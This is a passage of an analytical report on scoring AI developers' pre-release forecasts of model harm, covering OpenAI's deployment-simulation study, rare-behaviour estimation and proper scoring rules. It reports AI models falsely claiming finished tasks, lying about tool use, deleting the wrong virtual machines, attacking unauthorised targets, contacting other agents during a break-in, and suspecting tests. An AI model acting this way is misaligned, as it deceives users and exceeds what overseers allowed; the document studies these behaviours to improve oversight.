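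Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance in choosing questions, because the most important ones may take decades to settle and quicker ones may not matter. They propose asking about a cluster of early indicators, each closely linked to the eventual harm but only weakly linked to the other indicators. For a model that might help attackers shut down a hospital, one indicator could be whether outside testers can get it to write working attack code for hospital equipment within 90 days.

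To compare indicators before any of them settles, they ask skilled forecasters how likely the harm would be if the indicator happened and if it did not. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, their measure is

**evidence ratio = gap between the two average forecasts / average spread of opinion within each case**

Suppose a panel gives a hospital attack an average chance of 6% if the testers succeed and 1% if they fail, and the estimates in each case have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The ratio of the difference between the averages to the standard deviation is 5 / 2, or 2.5. If the averages were 3.1% and 2.9%, the ratio would be 0.1 and the question would be almost useless. The paper's example of a useless indicator is whether the Red Sox win the World Series. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this method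 by asking experts for informative questions about AI risk.

A high ratio means only that the panel believes the indicator matters. Karger and colleagues admit that nobody knows how quickly the link between early indicators and later outcomes fades. Counting near misses instead of disasters has a similar weakness, because the number of near misses per disaster is unknown and may change when the company adds a safeguard.

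Another substitute is agreement with other forecasters. In reciprocal scoring, which the same paper recommends, organisers randomly split highly accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. These predictions can be scored within days, even for a question about 2050. Earlier work by Karger and others found that they were often as accurate as direct forecasts of events. But two teams can share a misconception, and the method fails if they collude or settle on an obvious number to save effort. A company could adapt the method by paying developers to predict the median forecast of an independent panel. The panel should come from outside the company, since colleagues will learn each other's numbers.

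Scoring developers against a panel also loses information that only the developers have. An engineer who has seen an alarming test result, and expects the panel not to know about it, earns more by predicting the panel's lower forecast than by giving an honest one. The company can reduce this problem by letting engineers send evidence to the panel before it forecasts. For questions that do settle, Karger and colleagues suggest rewarding such evidence by how much it reduces other forecasters' squared errors. If an engineer's note moves the panel from 10% to 30% and the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.81 to 0.49, and the engineer gets credit for the difference of 0.32.

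The choice of panel members may matter more than any of this. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, spent four months discussing threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much, despite incentives to share their best arguments. So a developer scored against specialists would have to report a higher risk for the same model than one scored against superforecasters.

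### Did the model cause the harm, and how much should it count?

Suppose a man with chest pains asks a chatbot what to do, the chatbot tells him to rest, and he dies the next day. He might have stayed at home without that advice. Under the EU code, the company must report the death if its model "directly or indirectly" led to it, or if the company suspects with reasonable likelihood that it did. This rule suits a regulator who wants to hear early about possible dangers, but it is a poor basis for a bonus because whether the death counts depends on how suspicious the company chooses to be.

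A company can avoid much of the difficulty by asking whether the model was involved in a harm, rather than whether it caused it. For example, it could ask whether anyone will die or go to hospital within a week of getting advice from the model that two doctors judge unsafe. The doctors need only the conversation and the medical outcome, and they don't have to decide what the person would have done without the model. If the company wants to ask about causation, a panel can answer yes when it thinks the harm would probably not have happened without the model. The panel can start from the root-cause analysis that the code already requires, which describes the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed.

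A written finding that the model caused a death could be used in a lawsuit, so a developer's legal department will prefer a vaguer one. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing, though the firm adds that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. A ruling made to calculate someone's bonus has no such assurance, which is another reason to ask whether the model was involved in a death rather than whether it caused one.

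Severity weights decide how much each question contributes to a forecaster's total score. The EU's reporting deadlines seem to reflect urgency rather than severity, since a company gets five days to report a security breach and ten to report a death. The company therefore has to choose its own weights. It could start by asking how much money or delay it would accept to prevent each harm, and then cap the largest weights so that one rare event does not decide the whole bonus.

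The weight must belong to the question, whatever the answer turns out to be. It is tempting to penalise an error more heavily when harm occurs, since underestimating a disaster is worse than overestimating one. Suppose the company uses the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), and multiplies the penalty by *w* when the event happens. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* then expects the smallest penalty from reporting

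**q = w × p / (w × p + 1 − p)**

If *w* is 5, someone who believes the risk is 10% should report 0.5 / 1.4, or about 36%. Readers of the forecast will then think the release is far more dangerous than its engineers do. Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters should report their true beliefs, and that decision-makers should afterwards allow for the greater harm of a missed disaster. For example, an executive who receives an honest forecast of 10% can reasonably delay the launch.

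### Who settles the questions

Scored forecasters have a financial interest in the answers, so neither they nor managers whose bonuses depend on the same forecasts should choose the questions, choose the sample, label the cases or hear disputes. If they chose the questions, they could pick easy ones. The people who settle the answers should not see the forecasts until they have finished, because knowing that a popular colleague would score better if the answer were "no" can influence even a fair-minded judge.

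A measurement team that reports to the independent risk executive can probably settle questions about counted misbehaviours. Questions about incidents need more judgement. Internal audit would be a better place for appeals than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether to publish an incident when staff disagree. The group may also review decisions to move a model to its next stage, so if it settled forecast questions, it would sometimes be judging the results of its own approvals.

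Outside judges are useful when the whole company would prefer one answer. Under the EU code, an assessor counts as "independent external" only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, which would rule out a firm that relies on the company's fees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The pilot's protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, and a company could use a similar arrangement to settle forecasts.

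### When forecasts are due

The best deadline for a forecast is just after the main test results arrive and just before the people who decide on the launch meet. On the first day of training, there is little evidence to base a forecast on, and a forecast made after the launch decision can't influence it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, provides two such moments. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. During research the model stays in an isolated environment. Once staff use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞. Public release then brings far more users, some of whom will try to make the model do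 harm.

Developers should therefore submit one set of forecasts before the review for staff use and another, informed by what staff have seen, before the review for public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited staff use of one model revealed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed, and that the company paused access. Whoever writes the questions should add new ones after such a discovery. The first set of forecasts stays on record unchanged, so that a company can see how much its developers learned between the two reviews.

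An earlier deadline for forecasts may become practical. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have structured safety documents before continuing a training run for an advanced model, and forecasts about the run could go in the same file. If a review blocks the next stage, the company has to void the questions about that stage because they have no answers.

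### Six questions for one release

Here is a possible set of questions for an imaginary chatbot that can also write code and use other software. The second forecast is due before the review for staff use, and the other five are due before the review for public release. The time windows for those five start on release day unless the question says otherwise.

| Question | Data and judge | Weight |
|---|---|---|
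| 1. How many of every 100,000 app responses will falsely report a finished task in the first 30 days? | A fixed classifier labels ten million random responses; the measurement team checks 400 flagged cases and 400 near the threshold | 1 |
| 2. In what percentage of staff coding sessions will the model try to get round an access restriction during the first four weeks of staff use? | The monitoring system covers every session; security staff outside the product group read the flagged ones | 2 |
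| 3. What percentage of its answers to health questions in Portuguese will be unsafe in the first 30 days? | Two doctors apply a written standard to 3,000 random answers; a third breaks ties | 2 |
| 4. Will the model enter a computer system without permission in the first 90 days, whether or not it does damage? | A panel of two internal auditors and an outside security expert reads the incident log and outside complaints | 2 |
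| 5. Will the company have sent the AI Office a serious-incident report under Measure 9.3 about this model within 180 days, without later clearing the model? | The same panel reads the latest reports; it can answer yes if the company should have reported and did not | 2 |
| 6. What median probability will an outside panel give that this model contributes to a cyberattack that closes a hospital within five years? | Five experts forecast separately the day after the deadline; internal audit calculates the median | 1 |

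The rules for disputes and missing logs are the same as for the repaired question above. The question about false reports has a low weight because such reports are mostly a nuisance, and the hospital question has a low weight because its answer is only an opinion. A single bad break-in could settle both the fourth and fifth questions, so neither has a weight above 2. The panel can overrule the company on the fifth question because otherwise a forecaster who had put the risk at 1% would benefit if the company kept quiet.

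## How accurately developers can predict harm before release

Forecast-based pay makes sense only if somebody can predict deployment harm more accurately than by reusing the last release's figures, and if some people or teams predict better than others. The bonus would reward luck if nobody could beat the old figures, and would amount to a general pay rise with added administration if everyone predicted equally well. OpenAI has published good evidence on whether harm can be predicted, but there is very little evidence on whether some developers predict it better than others.

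### Replaying old conversations through a new model

In June 2026 OpenAI published the most direct test so far. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked whether deployment simulation could forecast the production rates of the company's own models. Their method has five steps:

1. The team takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cuts each one off after a user's message.
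2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team adds any important new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions for the AI model that labels the replies, and counts how often each misbehaviour occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, the team labels real conversations in the same way and compares the two rates.

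Suppose a user asked the old model last month to check a spreadsheet for errors. The new model receives the same request and replies that it has checked every row, although it opened only the first sheet. The labelling model counts this as one false report of a finished task.

The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven were content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with the newest model, GPT-5.4. They left out business customers, outside programmers, OpenAI's staff, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. The main results therefore describe ordinary chat, where a model has fewer chances to do damage than an agent with access to a company's servers.

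One advantage of simulated conversations over traditional tests is that models rarely recognise them as tests. When asked to sort conversations into real use and evaluations, GPT-5.2 labelled as evaluations 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts tested foresight, because the researchers made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, so they could not fit the forecasts to the results. The outcomes came from the period 7 to 21 days after launch. A company paying bonuses for accurate forecasts should still refuse one revised six weeks after launch.

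### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. That is accurate enough for a manager to know whether to expect ten cases or a hundred. However, for GPT-5.4, reusing the previous model's rates would also have given a median error of about 1.5-fold.

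Six of the 20 categories show how much the results varied. The figures are cases per 100,000 responses, and the forecasts date from 20 April.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools or their results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Falsely claiming to have finished a task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
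| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the kind of forecast a company would want to pay for. The rate of lies about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. In the third row, the rate of false claims barely changed, so the old figure missed by only 3, while the simulation missed by 22. An engineer paid only for beating the old figure would have earned nothing on that row by copying the simulation.

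The researchers also checked how well the simulation predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common, and compared it with OpenAI's older test, which uses real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Among disallowed-content categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the older test in 7 of 13. Those 13 cases come from three releases, and only four concern GPT-5.4. Three of the older test's six misses were for extremism, where it had found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. When rates changed by less than 1.5-fold, neither did much better than chance: the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the older test in 9 of 14.

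The assumption that rates would stay the same as the previous model's was much harder to beat. On Williams and colleagues' registered scoring formula, the simulation did better than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). A simulation with no advantage would produce a result at least this favourable about two times in three. The forecasts from before the release did no better (p = 0.64). The April set looked more promising (p = 0.20) until the team found that it had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. This typing error made the previous model's rates look like worse predictors than they were, and would have led a company to pay some bonuses in error if it had already paid them on that comparison.

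Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did best where rates changed. It came closer than the old figure in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. Part of this contrast is automatic, because a forecast of no change must miss by at least 1.5-fold in the first group and by less in the second. Nobody knew before the release which group a category would fall into. Still, a warning that the rate of lies about tools will triple is more useful to managers than a slightly better estimate of a rate that stays the same, so a simulation can be worth running even if it does worse than the old figure on average.

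### Why the worst forecast was wrong by a factor of 21

The last row of the table shows the study's largest error for GPT-5.4, on a misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before that release if OpenAI had been running the audit then. So the method could detect the problem, but two models later it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the true rate was 35.2.

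To find the cause of such errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The replay did not reproduce the real rates, as a perfect simulation would have, and this mismatch explained most of the largest errors. Without the mismatch, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the system serving customers, and they have since fixed it.

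Changes in what users asked for caused less error, but they limit accuracy in a way that better software can't fix. In the typical category, a single model's rate varied more from week to week than the rate changed from one model to the next. OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions caused some of that variation.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on files and websites that change. Running an unreleased agent on real files and websites could cause the harm that the company is trying to forecast. The researchers therefore had a second AI model simulate the agent's tool responses. They gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. When the simulator had these resources, the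 judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. Random guessing would give 50%.

### What OpenAI has forecast since

OpenAI now puts some of these forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce harassment in 8.6 of every 100,000 responses. It forecasts about the same amount of disallowed content overall as for GPT-5.5, but 40% more sexual content and roughly 30% fewer false claims to have finished work.

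According to the same card, OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation so much since making them. The company promised to prioritize such checks in future. A research team can reasonably give up a check to get a better tool, but a bonus scheme could not work that way, because every engineer's forecast for GPT-5.5 would have gone unscored. A company that pays for forecasts has to keep the old measuring procedure running, alongside the new one if necessary, until it has scored every forecast that depends on it.

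OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, when used by its own staff for coding, would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one such case, the model could not find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it chose three others, killed the processes running on them and removed working files. Monitoring of staff use found an increase similar in size to the forecast. This gives the forecast some support, but OpenAI based part of the simulation behind it on staff conversations with a near-final version of the same model, so it had already seen the model in the kind of use it was forecasting.

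OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has a forecast only for staff coding. Across 54,218 replayed tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for actions of this serious kind and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, the forecast is too low. OpenAI reports that the gap in flags between Astra and Sol remained after it excluded tasks in which either model showed such signs.

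The forecasting section of the Astra card does not compare the GPT-5.6 forecasts for ordinary users with what happened. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, list no forecasts of disallowed content in their chapters on model safety. Through October, GPT-5.4 appears to be the only model with both a blinded set of forecasts and the measured outcomes published. The evidence that developers can predict harm therefore consists largely of 20 numbers from one release.

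### Misbehaviour too rare to sample

A simulation can only reveal failures that appear in its sample. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. But a product with 100 million conversations a week would produce ten such failures a week on average.

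*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to extrapolate from a small set of test questions to a set up to a thousand times larger. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so every question has some probability of producing a given misbehaviour, such as helping someone make a dangerous chemical. This probability is tiny for most questions but much higher for a few. The researchers found that the highest probability in a set rises predictably as the set grows, so they could use the small set to forecast the highest probability in the larger one. The method assumes that real users will ask the same mix of questions as the testers.

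Developers can also sample the dangerous conversations more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Suppose 1% of conversations concern hacking. A company replays 100,000 of these and finds 20 in which the model helps an attacker, or one in 5,000. If the model never does this in the other 99% of conversations, the overall rate is one in 500,000. An ordinary random sample would need about ten million conversations to find 20 cases. Williams and colleagues suggest adding this kind of sampling to deployment simulation, and cite Jones's paper and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) as groundwork.

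These techniques would give developers a basis for estimating the probability of a rare event. They do not help much if a new model can do something it had no chance to do in any earlier conversation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 were a harder test of developers' foresight than any study. In August METR, an outside evaluator, investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. It found that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated.

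No published forecast appears to have covered the break-in. The closest was the GPT-5.6 card of the same month, which warned that the model was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what users intended. But that forecast was about a released model doing staff coding work, while the break-in happened during a test and mainly involved an internal research model. Replaying any number of ChatGPT conversations would not have revealed it.

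After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measured this tendency. It took some of the hardest problems from the same kind of cybersecurity test and planted an easier target, which the model had no permission to attack, in the surrounding infrastructure. At its highest reasoning setting and without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases. In 43% of a sample of its attempts, it speculated about whether other agents were present and whether it could contact them. Astra never attacked the planted target. Such a test is much easier to design after a break-in than before one, but the result suggests that OpenAI missed the tendency more because it hadn't thought to test for it than because it had no way to do so.

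Even with the right test, somebody has to judge what the result means for real use. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra went after targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. To make a forecast from these results, a developer would need to know how carefully colleagues word their instructions. A security engineer who reads those instructions every day might be able to estimate this.

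### Do some developers forecast better than others?

In the June study, every OpenAI forecast was a rate produced by a simulation, so any engineer with access to the results could have copied it. If a company paid its engineers for accuracy under those conditions, they would all submit the same figures and collect the same bonus. The bonus would reward the quality of the simulator, which most of them did not build.

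Where a simulation exists, its output should be the baseline, and the company should pay for improvements on it. The published figures suggest that such improvements are possible. For harassment, the simulation predicted rates of 38.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1 and 29.2 for GPT-5.2. The measured rates were 70.4 and 56.0, about 1.8 and 1.9 times as high. An engineer who knew this could have multiplied the simulation's 36.5 for GPT-5.4 by the average ratio, 1.87, and forecast 68, which is much closer to the measured rate of 63.4.

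That example benefits from hindsight, and the same correction would have failed for hate speech. There the simulated rate was too low for GPT-5.1 and too high for GPT-5.2, so the earlier errors offered no obvious correction. For calculator hacking, the previous model's rate was 11 per 100,000, and an engineer who saw the simulated rate fall to 1.7 could have asked whether anything in training explained the drop. If nothing did, the engineer could have tested whether replaying the old model in the simulator reproduced the old rate. Engineers also know about changes that old conversations can't reflect, such as a new tool that users will get in the second week after launch.

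Forecasters' accuracy will depend partly on the data they can access. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average. In the main study's comparison, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent private data. Insiders therefore have an advantage in ordinary chat, but not a huge one. The public data did far worse for the six categories most relevant to agents, so the case for paying insiders is stronger there.

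None of this shows that one insider forecasts better than another. Chan raised this doubt in 2024 in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, which proposed what he called prediction evaluations. In his main example, a developer gives a regulator a model and its test results. The regulator writes new, more varied tests and describes them to the developer, who has to predict, without running the model, whether it will pass each one. A developer who is right about half the time on these yes-or-no questions probably does not understand the model very well. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows little more than the model's size and how much computing power was used to train it.

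Chan was unsure whether the exercise would be worthwhile, because a company that distrusts its tests could run more of them instead. He also thought that accuracy might not differ enough between forecasters, or between models, to justify measuring it case by case, since perhaps nobody can predict test results reliably. He offered no data, and the OpenAI study doesn't resolve this because it had no individual forecasters to compare.

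In the geopolitical forecasting tournaments that gave superforecasters their name, the people who did best in one year mostly stayed ahead in the next, which gives some reason for optimism about forecasting harm. But those tournaments had hundreds of questions about many unrelated events. Twenty misbehaviour rates from one release are a much weaker test of skill, because a single flaw in the simulator can push many of them in the same direction, and a forecaster who happened to distrust the simulator can then score well by luck.

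A company can test Chan's doubt cheaply before it pays anyone. It could give thirty engineers the same simulation results, ask each to predict twenty rates, and rank them by how much their predictions improve on the simulation's. It could then repeat this at the next release to see whether the same engineers rank near the top. If they don't, the company would do better to spend the bonus money on the simulator.

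## Scoring the forecasts

After settling the questions, a company needs a formula to score each forecast against its outcome. Engineers who know the formula will tend to write whatever scores best under it. The company therefore wants a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect their best score when they report their true beliefs, but several formulas that look fair aren't proper.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

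For a yes-or-no question with stated probability *r* and outcome *x* (1 or 0), the Brier score is

**Brier score = (r − x)²**

and lower is better. An engineer who gives a break-in a 20% chance scores 0.64 if it happens and 0.04 if it does not. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier proposed the rule in 1950 because he wanted one that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

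The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

**logarithmic score = −log(r) if the harm happens, −log(1 − r) if it does not**

With natural logarithms, the same engineer scores 1.61 if the break-in happens and 0.22 if it does not.

The proof that the Brier score is proper takes one line. An engineer who believes the probability is *p* and reports *r* expects a score of

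**p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)**

The engineer's report does not affect the last term. The term before it is zero when *r* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the engineer does best by reporting honestly.

If the company instead uses the gap between *r* and *x* without squaring it, the expected penalty is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r, which equals p + r(1 − 2p). When *p* is below one half, this rises with *r*, so the best report is zero. An engineer who believes the risk is 20% expects a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 20% and 0.20 for reporting 0%. Most serious harms are less likely than not, so a company that used this score would receive mostly forecasts of 0%.

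Even a proper scoring rule may not encourage honest forecasts if people care about more than their average payment. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give the example of an analyst who receives 100 minus 100 times the Brier score. If the analyst believes an event has a 75% chance, an honest report pays 93.75 if the event happens and 43.75 if it doesn't, for an expected average of 81.25. A cautious analyst may prefer to report 50%, which pays 75 whatever happens. With a rare harm, the same caution would push forecasts up towards 50%. Spreading the bonus over many small, unrelated questions reduces this temptation.

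Every convex (bowl-shaped) curve produces a proper rule, so there are infinitely many. The curve's height at each belief from 0 to 1 is the payment that an honest forecaster with that belief expects. The payments for a report of *r* come from a straight line that touches the curve at *r* without crossing it. The line's height at 1 is the payment if the harm happens, and its height at 0 is the payment if it does not. A person who believes *p* but reports *r* expects a payment equal to the line's height at *p*. The curve is never below this line, so the person would expect at least as much from reporting *p*. Liu and Saona credit this result to Leonard Savage, who also showed that every proper rule arises in this way.

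*A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) shows that a designer can choose almost any schedule of payments for the case where the harm happens, provided the payment never falls as the stated probability rises. Some schedule for the case where it doesn't happen will then make the pair proper.

### Forecasts of rare harms

The Brier and logarithmic scores treat rare events differently. Suppose a harm has a 2% chance of happening, and three engineers forecast 0.1%, 2% and 10%.

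| Forecast | Brier if it happens | Brier if not | Brier on average | Logarithmic if it happens | Logarithmic if not | Logarithmic on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 0.01996 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.139 |
| 2% | 0.960 | 0.0004 | 0.01960 | 3.91 | 0.020 | 0.098 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.01 | 0.02600 | 2.30 | 0.105 | 0.149 |

If a company deducts $10,000 times the Brier score from a bonus and the true chance of harm is 2%, an engineer who forecasts 0.1% loses only $3.61 more on average than one who forecasts 2%. An engineer who forecasts 10% loses $64 more. The Brier score therefore gives engineers almost no reason to find out whether a harm happens once in fifty releases or once in a thousand.

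The logarithmic score can be compared fairly with the Brier deduction if it is scaled so that a forecast of 50% also costs the developer $2,500. If the true probability of harm is 2%, a developer who forecasts 0.1% then loses $148 more on average than one who forecasts 2%, and a developer who forecasts 10% loses $185 more. The logarithmic score is the better choice for rare and serious harms.

However, if the harm happens, the engineer who wrote 0.1% owes almost $25,000, and anyone who wrote 0% owes an infinite amount. The company can cap the debt at almost $25,000 by scoring every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, and every forecast above 99.9% as 99.9%. Someone who believes the risk is 0.01% can still write that, since they couldn't expect a better score from any other forecast. The company stops rewarding people for distinguishing a risk of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand, but it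 could hardly check that difference anyway.

Smoothing solves the same problem when a forecast comes from a count. Williams and colleagues added 0.5 to each count of cases and 1 to the number of responses. If a simulation of 100,000 responses contains no extremist output, the smoothed forecast is about 0.5 per 100,000, so a single real case produces a large but finite penalty.

Luck affects both scores. If each of twenty releases has an independent 2% risk of causing the harm, there is a 67% chance that none does. In that case, an engineer who forecast 0.1% every time scores better under both rules than one who honestly forecast 2%.

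### Scoring a rate

For rates, Williams and colleagues registered a version of the logarithmic score called the binomial negative log-likelihood. If *q* is the forecast rate and the company finds *K* cases in *N* responses, then

**likelihood score = −[K log(q) + (N − K) log(1 − q)] / N**

This scoring rule treats each response as a separate yes-or-no question, gives each the same forecast *q*, and averages the logarithmic scores. The rule is proper, and lower scores are better.

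Suppose an engineer believes there is an 80% chance that a misbehaviour will occur in 10 of every 100,000 responses, and a 20% chance that an unfixed bug will push the rate to 60. The mean is 20 and the median is 10. Under the likelihood score or the squared error, the engineer's best report is 20. If the company instead deducts a fixed sum for each point of error, the best report is 10, and managers who read it will not learn about the bug. Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that anyone who asks for a single number must either reveal the scoring formula beforehand, or say whether they want the mean, the median or something else and use a formula that rewards it.

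Percentage errors are worse because they favour low forecasts. They are calculated by dividing by the outcome, so an overestimate can be wrong by thousands of per cent but an underestimate by at most 100%. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price, a statistician who knew the true process forecast the correct mean every day, while a rival always forecast 0.05. The rival's average percentage error was about one-eighteenth of the statistician's. Yet in three of the four business surveys Gneiting collected, between 44% and 52% of respondents used this measure. A company that used it to score harm forecasts too would be paying engineers to underestimate harm.

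A company that wants to learn about the bug can ask for the full probability distribution, 80% on 10 and 20% on 60. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a proper rule for scoring it, the continuous ranked probability score, which applies the Brier score at every possible threshold and adds up the results. They also report that under any such rule, two forecasts can disagree completely about the most extreme outcomes and still have almost the same expected score. No score can therefore reliably identify who understands the worst cases.

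### OpenAI's forecasts with a bonus attached

Who gets paid can depend on the scoring formula. Suppose a team at OpenAI had submitted the simulation's 20 rates for GPT-5.4 as its own forecasts, and the company had promised the team a bonus if those forecasts beat the previous model's rates on the likelihood score.

The team would have earned nothing, because its total score over the 20 categories was 64.6 points worse than the baseline's, where one point is 10⁻⁵. It lost 99.6 points on fabricated facts, which it had badly underestimated, and gained 97.4 on lies about tools. If the fabricated facts category were excluded, the team would have won by 35 points. Extremist output rose from 0.9 to 4.6 per 100,000. The team forecast 1.3, which was closer than the baseline's forecast and gained it 1.4 points.

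Frequent misbehaviours dominate the score because the penalty for a given proportional error grows with the rate. A forecast of half the true rate loses about 0.19 times the true rate, which is 58 points if the true rate is 300 per 100,000 and one point if it is 5. In effect, every case has equal weight in the score, whether the model invented a fact or praised a terrorist group.

The company can correct this by weighting the points by severity. If it multiplies them by 20 for extremism, help with violent crime, sexual content involving minors and unsafe assistance with self-harm, the team wins by 2.9 points. With a weight of 19 the team would still lose, and nobody could justify choosing 20 over 19, so the company has to fix the weights before it sees any forecasts. Doing so also keeps the score proper. But the weights make the bonus depend on small counts. The measured rate of extremist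 output, for example, represents only about 30 cases in a sample of 700,000.

Another option is to score ratios, so that forecasting 2 when the answer is 4 is as bad as forecasting 200 when the answer is 400. Williams and colleagues mostly describe their errors this way, because they care more about large multiplicative errors than about absolute ones. If the company averages the logarithms of these error factors, the team does better on the published rates, with a typical error of 1.75-fold against 1.80-fold for the baseline. If it averages the factors themselves, the team does worse, with an average of 2.60 against 2.05, because its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low.

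Neither ratio score rewards an honest report of the mean. The engineer who expects a rate of 10 or 60 does best by reporting 10, the median, if the company averages logarithms. If it averages plain factors, the best report is about 12, which is neither the mean nor the median. A proper ratio score for the mean does exist. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, use it under the name QLIKE to judge forecasts of financial volatility. With *m* as the measured rate, one way to write it is

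**ratio score = m/q − log(m/q) − 1**

Gneiting shows that any score that rewards forecasting the mean must come from a convex curve, as this one does. The engineer who expects either 10 or 60, with a mean of 20, should therefore report 20. The score penalizes underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, with a penalty of 16 for a forecast 20 times too low and 2 for one 20 times too high. The team's penalty for calculator hacking alone is 16.7, and it loses with a total penalty of 20.7 against 7.3. Without that category, it would have won with 4.1 against 6.3.

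| Formula | Result for the team | Bonus | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score, equal weights | Loses by 64.6 points | No | A few frequent misbehaviours decide the result |
| Likelihood score, weight of 20 for four grave categories | Wins by 2.9 points | Yes | Small counts decide the result |
| Average logarithm of the error factor | Wins, 1.75-fold to 1.80-fold | Yes | Engineers can ignore a small chance of a surge |
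| Proper ratio score | Loses, 20.7 to 7.3 | No | One bad underestimate can outweigh everything else |
| Number of categories closer than the baseline | Wins 11 of 20 | Yes | Engineers gain by reporting numbers just above or below the baseline |

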